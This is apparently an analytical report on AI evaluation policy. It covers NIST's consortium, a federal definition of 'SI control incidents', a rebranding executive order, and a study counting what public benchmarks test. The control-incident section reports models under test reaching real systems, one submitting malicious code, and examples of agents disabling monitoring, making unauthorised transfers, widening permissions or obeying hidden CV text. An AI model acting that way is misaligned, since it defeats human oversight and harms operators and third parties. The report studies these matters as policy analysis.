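In 2024 NIST listed five working groups: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Red-teaming and safety no longer have their own groups, which is some evidence that the emphasis has moved toward general measurement. But a list of groups doesn't show what their members did. FedScoop found no public record of the old consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so the new consortium's output can't be compared with the old one's.

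The new consortium may not be much easier to follow. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST said that it expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August and that much of the previous work would continue. Members may describe their participation only in an approved statement, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI. They must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. An engineer who thought the consortium was neglecting dangerous capabilities could not simply say so in public as a member.

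### Defining an "SI control incident"

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed that models under test had entered real outside systems. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

In October, three American agencies published a definition that covers much of this behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, and the policies can be implicit. "Uninstructed" means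 that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

| Event | Control incident? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent switches off its monitoring to finish sooner | Yes, if significant | Nobody told it to defeat the control |
| Hidden text in a CV makes a recruitment agent rank the applicant first | No | An adversary directed the action |
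| A terrorist persuades an agent to plan an attack | No | An adversary directed the action |
| An agent makes an unauthorised bank transfer | Yes, if significant | The action need not involve hacking |
| Tarnside's agents slowly widen their permissions at 2,000 companies | Probably | No minimum number of casualties or amount of damage |

The agencies call an event a control incident when an AI causes it and a cybersecurity incident when its target is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without permission.

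A cyber test that goes wrong is harder to classify. Suppose testers tell an agent to break into a mock company, and a configuration error gives it a route into a real one. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible example of a control incident, and the testers' implicit policy was clearly to leave real companies alone. But the testers asked for a break-in, so a developer could argue that the agent only followed instructions. Whether the agent had reason to notice that the target was real would probably matter, although the definition doesn't mention it.

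*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) is intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, particularly those working with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices, which are all voluntary, may also be useful to companies that deploy such agents.

The document appears to respond to the 2026 cases, since it covers incidents during training and evaluation and aims to help the industry deal with systems that don't act "as intended or authorized". But its introduction and definitions name no particular case, and NIST had begun work on the subject before the companies' disclosures that summer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on 14 May where more than 400 people discussed attacks on AI systems, as well as harm from misuse,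 malfunction and unintended actions. The AI Action Plan had prompted that work, and the disclosures probably made it more urgent.

NIST's 2025 outline for a testing standard did not list systems that act against their operators among its typical concerns. Fifteen months later, after the agency's centre had dropped "safety" from its name, NIST helped to define that danger. The definition doesn't require anyone to test for it, but it gives evaluators a reason to record misconduct they find while testing something else. A test of hacking skill can therefore also provide evidence about whether a model stays within its limits.

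### A new term with the old definition

The "SI" in these documents comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's argument that current systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older term.

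The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing federal definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That includes spam filters, whereas researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

Agencies must use the new term in future reports, policy documents, websites and correspondence. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. A supplier that had to test an AI system on 28 September therefore had to run the same test on 30 September. Government rarely comes this close to changing a word without changing its definition, and no test changed as a direct result. But little time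 has passed since then, and agencies have applied the order unevenly. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement on "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

Wiley Rein warns that the new term may cause federal language to diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and SC 42's standards also use that term. If a federal contract asks for tests of "SI systems", a supplier might argue that its simple classifier is not superintelligent and needs no test, unless the contract cites the statutory definition.

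A new legal definition would have more serious effects. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one. That deadline fell on 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the old statutory definition as the current one. Congress would have to pass any replacement, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. If Congress wrote that narrower meaning into the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, the agency could shift its attention from ordinary systems, such as recruitment software, toward the most capable models.

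## How testing effort is distributed, and what explains it

A shift like that would be hard to see from outside, because few people have tried to count what evaluators test for. The most direct attempt covers public benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which companies report scores. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and propensities that the EU's Code of Practice lists as sources of systemic risk.

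### Sorting the questions

The Code's list has 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. To choose benchmarks, the researchers read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They dropped coding and mathematics tests as largely irrelevant to safety and kept five others: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that models used to do poorly on) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, to see whether it would cover more of the list.

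A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. One question could get several labels. To check these labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The researchers compared the two sets using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

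Those scores are good, but they are weak evidence of how well the model recognises questions about rare dangers. The model found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats in the whole collection, so the sample of 597 that the experts checked had about a 5% chance of including any of them.

The most common labels were hallucination (104,640 questions), discriminatory bias (56,249) and unreliable performance (36,258). Offensive hacking got 31 questions, power-seeking 15 and autonomy five. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

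The zeros are believable despite the weak check, because all six benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers. Testing whether a model evades its monitors requires giving it a task, some tools and a monitor, and watching what it does. The tiny number for biological and chemical threats depends more on which benchmarks the researchers picked. Their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but that test is not among the six.

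### Why the study has two sets of percentages

The study's first version reported that hallucination accounted for 53.7% of the questions and discriminatory bias for 28.9%. The revised version reports 61.6% for hallucination and puts unreliable performance second, at 31.2%. Both pairs of figures can be calculated from the counts in the revised version. The earlier figures are each label's total divided by all 194,955 questions. The later figures are averages of each label's share in the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700.

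| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Bias | Unreliable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | 76.6% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 6.9% | 92.7% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 83.0% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 73.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.1% | 0.3% | 74.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 93.4% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Share of all questions | 194,955 | 53.7% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
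| Average of the six shares | | 61.6% | 17.2% | 31.2% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because of the multiple labels. The study's totals by benchmark also differ slightly from its overall totals, by about 2% for hallucination. Bias drops to third place in the averages because a single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96.4% of the bias questions. Both calculations are valid, but the totals describe a question picked at random, while the averages describe a benchmark picked at random.

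The definitions behind the labels matter much more than the averaging. A wrong answer to any factual question counts as a hallucination, so MMLU supplies 88,648 hallucination questions. Prandi and colleagues concede that this mixes up not knowing something with making something up. Counting only TruthfulQA's 738 questions as hallucination questions, since they are meant to draw out falsehoods, would cut hallucination's share of all questions from 53.7% to 0.4%.

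Some of the labels look wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, the model gave 1,852 questions the label for hallucination, 1,852 the one for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 the one for unreliable performance. The near-identical totals suggest that it put the same three labels on the same questions. A labelling error seems likelier than the researchers' inference that this benchmark gives harmful use a very high priority. The benchmark tests expert knowledge and reasoning, and it is hard to believe that three-quarters of it examines whether a model would do harm.

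The same thing happens when the researchers group the labels under the Code's four specified risks, using their own grouping because the Code supplies none. Harmful manipulation has 88.2% coverage because they treat hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulation itself. Cyber offence has 0.8% coverage. Vanschoren came to nearly the opposite view in the same year, rating cyber tests as more mature than manipulation tests. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 carry the label for misalignment and 31 carry other labels. Most of the 813 are exam questions about ethical theories.

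### What a count of questions misses

The number of questions in a test is a poor guide to the money or staff it requires. Suppose Tarnside spends $500 running its coding agent through 100,000 benchmark questions and $500,000 on an uplift study in which novices attempt ten laboratory tasks. The benchmark would account for 99.99% of the test items but only 0.1% of the spending.

The study also leaves out the laboratories' own evaluations and confidential evaluations they commission from outsiders. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential work is not part of public accountability, so its absence from the count supports their point. That is a fair reply on the question they address, whether a regulator could rely on public benchmarks alone. But the count was an incomplete description of what was being tested in 2025, and it has become dated since. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 system cards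 report on evading monitors and speeding up AI research, both close to categories where the count found nothing.

Other evidence is mostly qualitative, such as Brundage and colleagues' account of third-party assessments and the review of companies that CSET cites. It suggests that a few rich companies and the evaluators they work with do most of the testing for catastrophic risks, while benchmarks anyone can run mostly test for ordinary failures.

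### What each explanation predicts

Definitions are one of several possible causes of this pattern. Each would leave different traces if it were the main one:

| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Tests change when the wording changes |
| Technical difficulty | Dangers go untested where methods are immature, whatever the documents require |
| Cost | Cheap tests are everywhere, expensive ones only at rich companies |
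| Commercial interest | Companies test what customers ask about and publish flattering results |
| Legal scope | Each body covers what its mandate names and little else |
| Who drafts | Committees with different members write different tests under the same mandate |

The Code's definitions cannot have caused the mix of topics in the benchmarks, because all six benchmarks existed before the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. MMLU was in circulation by January 2021, before CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21. Prandi and colleagues think the mix reflects "historical concerns and methodological convenience". Researchers worried about failures they could already observe, such as bias and misinformation, long before models could act with much autonomy.

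Wording can still affect later tests. The best example is the contrast between the American state laws, which refer to "expert-level assistance", and the Code, which refers to lower barriers for malicious actors. But a change in wording often doesn't change what gets tested, as when Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name.

### Difficulty and cost

In 2024 the COMPL-AI project worked in the opposite direction from Prandi and colleagues, starting from the AI Act's requirements and looking for ways to measure them in language models. It found no reliable way to measure some of them. The later drafting of standards fits that finding. Two years on, JTC 21 has finished a standard on quality management, which doesn't require measuring a model, while work on the separate parts on accuracy and robustness has only just begun.

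Even where a safety benchmark exists, it may measure something other than safety. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general capability. According to Prandi and colleagues' summary, general ability and scale often explain a high safety score better than any deliberate safety feature does. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on general ability and 42, 51, 63, 70 and 79 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is above 0.99, so a buyer who knows the general scores learns almost nothing from the safety scores, and a developer could claim "safety progress" just by training a bigger model.

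About 83% of the hallucination count comes from MMLU, where a model that knew more facts would score better without being any readier to admit what it doesn't know. Some newer tests avoid this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, so its greater ability produced a worse safety result.

Experts also widely agree that tests predict real use badly. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts attribute this to inflated scores and test environments that differ from real ones. The problem affects ordinary tests as well as tests for catastrophic risks.

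Technical difficulty explains fairly well why the six benchmarks have no questions on evading oversight or self-replication. It does not explain why they have so few on hacking and weapons, since an expert can write an exam question about virology as easily as one about law. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Publishing good questions and answers about making pathogens could help someone make them, so evaluators have a reason to keep such tests private, and a count of public benchmarks will miss them.

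Difficulty did not stop the laboratories either, so it can't fully explain what they choose to test. When Anthropic gave up its preset tests for catastrophic risk, it did not move to an easier subject.

Cost fits the overall pattern better than difficulty does. MMLU reuses existing academic and professional exams, and any company can run it. An uplift study needs volunteers, a laboratory and specialists, and the developers that pay for one are mostly the richest. But cost can't explain why those developers spend the money on studying pathogens rather than, for example, discrimination in recruitment, where a good field study would also be expensive.

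### What companies gain from testing

In the survey behind the count, all five companies reported MMLU scores, but only two reported BBQ and only two TruthfulQA. A company that wants customers has a reason to advertise what its model knows. Tiedrich also makes a commercial argument for better evaluation, that it would increase trust, adoption and the return on AI investments. That should encourage companies to pay for tests of reliability, but they have less incentive to pay for tests for rare disasters whose victims would mostly have no connection to them.

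Commercial interest explains the public benchmark scores fairly well, but it explains the system cards less well. OpenAI published a Critical rating for hacking, which obliged it to have stronger safeguards. Anthropic makes organisations apply for access to Mythos, which presumably reduces its sales. A dangerous rating may also advertise a powerful model, and companies may test for catastrophe to keep regulators away. But if commercial interest is stretched to cover flattering results, unflattering results and the fear of regulation, it no longer predicts much.

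### The scope of the Commission's request

Legal scope predicts the content of the European drafts better than anything else. In 2025, the European Commission replaced its 2023 request for standards with an amended one that covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but still leaves out general-purpose models. JTC 21's drafts follow the request closely, even on requirements that are hard to measure, such as protection of fundamental rights.

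The request has also delayed work on other subjects. According to ETUC, the technical board decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone registering any proposal not directly linked to the request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete. The board acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met market needs. It would also have postponed any proposal made that autumn for a European standard on testing for dangerous capabilities, however well defined its terms and however repeatable its tests.

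Scope explains much less of the testing done outside Europe's formal standards. AI laboratories began testing for biological and cyber abilities before any statute required it, and no mandate determined the contents of the MMLU benchmark.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained to the European Ombudsman, says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. If they do, and if they prefer tests they can easily pass, we would expect the draft standards to favor such tests.

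Outsiders can't readily check the premise. The European Commission has no official statistics on whom JTC 21's experts work for, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission relies on a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure doesn't measure how many hours each group works or how much influence it has, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

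Smaller organisations hold some important positions. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But participation takes years and costs a lot, which the Commission admits is a problem for such groups. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, including AI. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work, and according to ETUC, the small drafting groups were to consist of "already active experts". This is efficient but favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

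The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It adds that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would bar AI providers from taking part. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weaker one against disclosure, since experts could name their employers and keep their seats.

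The inquiry did little to make the records public. The European Commission (2025) had told the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from publishing membership lists and minutes, and that anyone interested could ask to join through a national standards body. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out to the Commission that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman, 2026).

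The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, but the summary mentions no order to publish minutes. This matters for the argument about definitions because minutes are where one would look for evidence that a committee dropped a danger because it had no repeatable test for it.

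Public evidence gives little support to the industry explanation. The civil society groups the Commission names represent consumers, workers, small firms, the environment, children and victims of discrimination, and none focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. A committee shaped by those groups would probably write about rights and everyday harms, but so would one that simply followed the AI Act. Separating the effect of membership from that of the mandate would require two committees with different members and the same mandate, and SC 42 and JTC 21 differ in both.

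### Providers that set their own standards

Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards their own AI systems have to meet. Much of the evidence on thresholds supports this, since SC 42's robustness draft, the European risk management draft and the Code all let providers set their own limits.

The providers with the most freedom test the most for catastrophe, though they should test the least if self-interest guided all of these choices. The frameworks that no outside body approves contain thresholds for pandemics and automated AI research, whereas the formal standards from public committees contain none. Cofone's argument therefore seems stronger about how strictly providers test than about what they test for. A company may sincerely investigate whether its model can help make a pathogen and still judge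 the results more leniently than an outsider would.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory organisation, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Such a body would probably name catastrophic risks in its standards, because its founders already test for them. It could also give auditors the common criteria they lack. But its founders would be the first companies to be judged against its pass marks.

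### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The opposite suspicion to the one about measurability is that attention to catastrophic risk displaces testing for harms that people already suffer. Some evidence supports this. Britain's renamed institute does not focus on bias, and the laboratories' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. A threshold commits a company to act on a result, whereas a bias score in a system card does not, so a manager who can fund only one more study has a reason to choose one on pathogens over one on bias.

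The imbalance is reversed when measured by the number of public benchmark questions, with 56,249 on bias and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. But the bias figure overstates how thoroughly bias is tested, because nearly all of those questions come from BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. They test little of how characteristics such as race and gender combine, or of what happens in a particular workplace, so a recruitment firm could run all of BBQ without learning whether its own product ranks women last.

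Neither count shows displacement, which would require one kind of testing to shrink over time as the other grows. The British institute's results from before its renaming, for instance, included no bias tests that could have been displaced. Specialists also can't move between kinds of testing as easily as money can. A virologist who stops testing for pathogens would be little help in auditing a recruitment tool. Competition is more plausible for money, executives' attention and regulators' time, and a company could show whether it happens by publishing what it spent on each kind of evaluation over several years.
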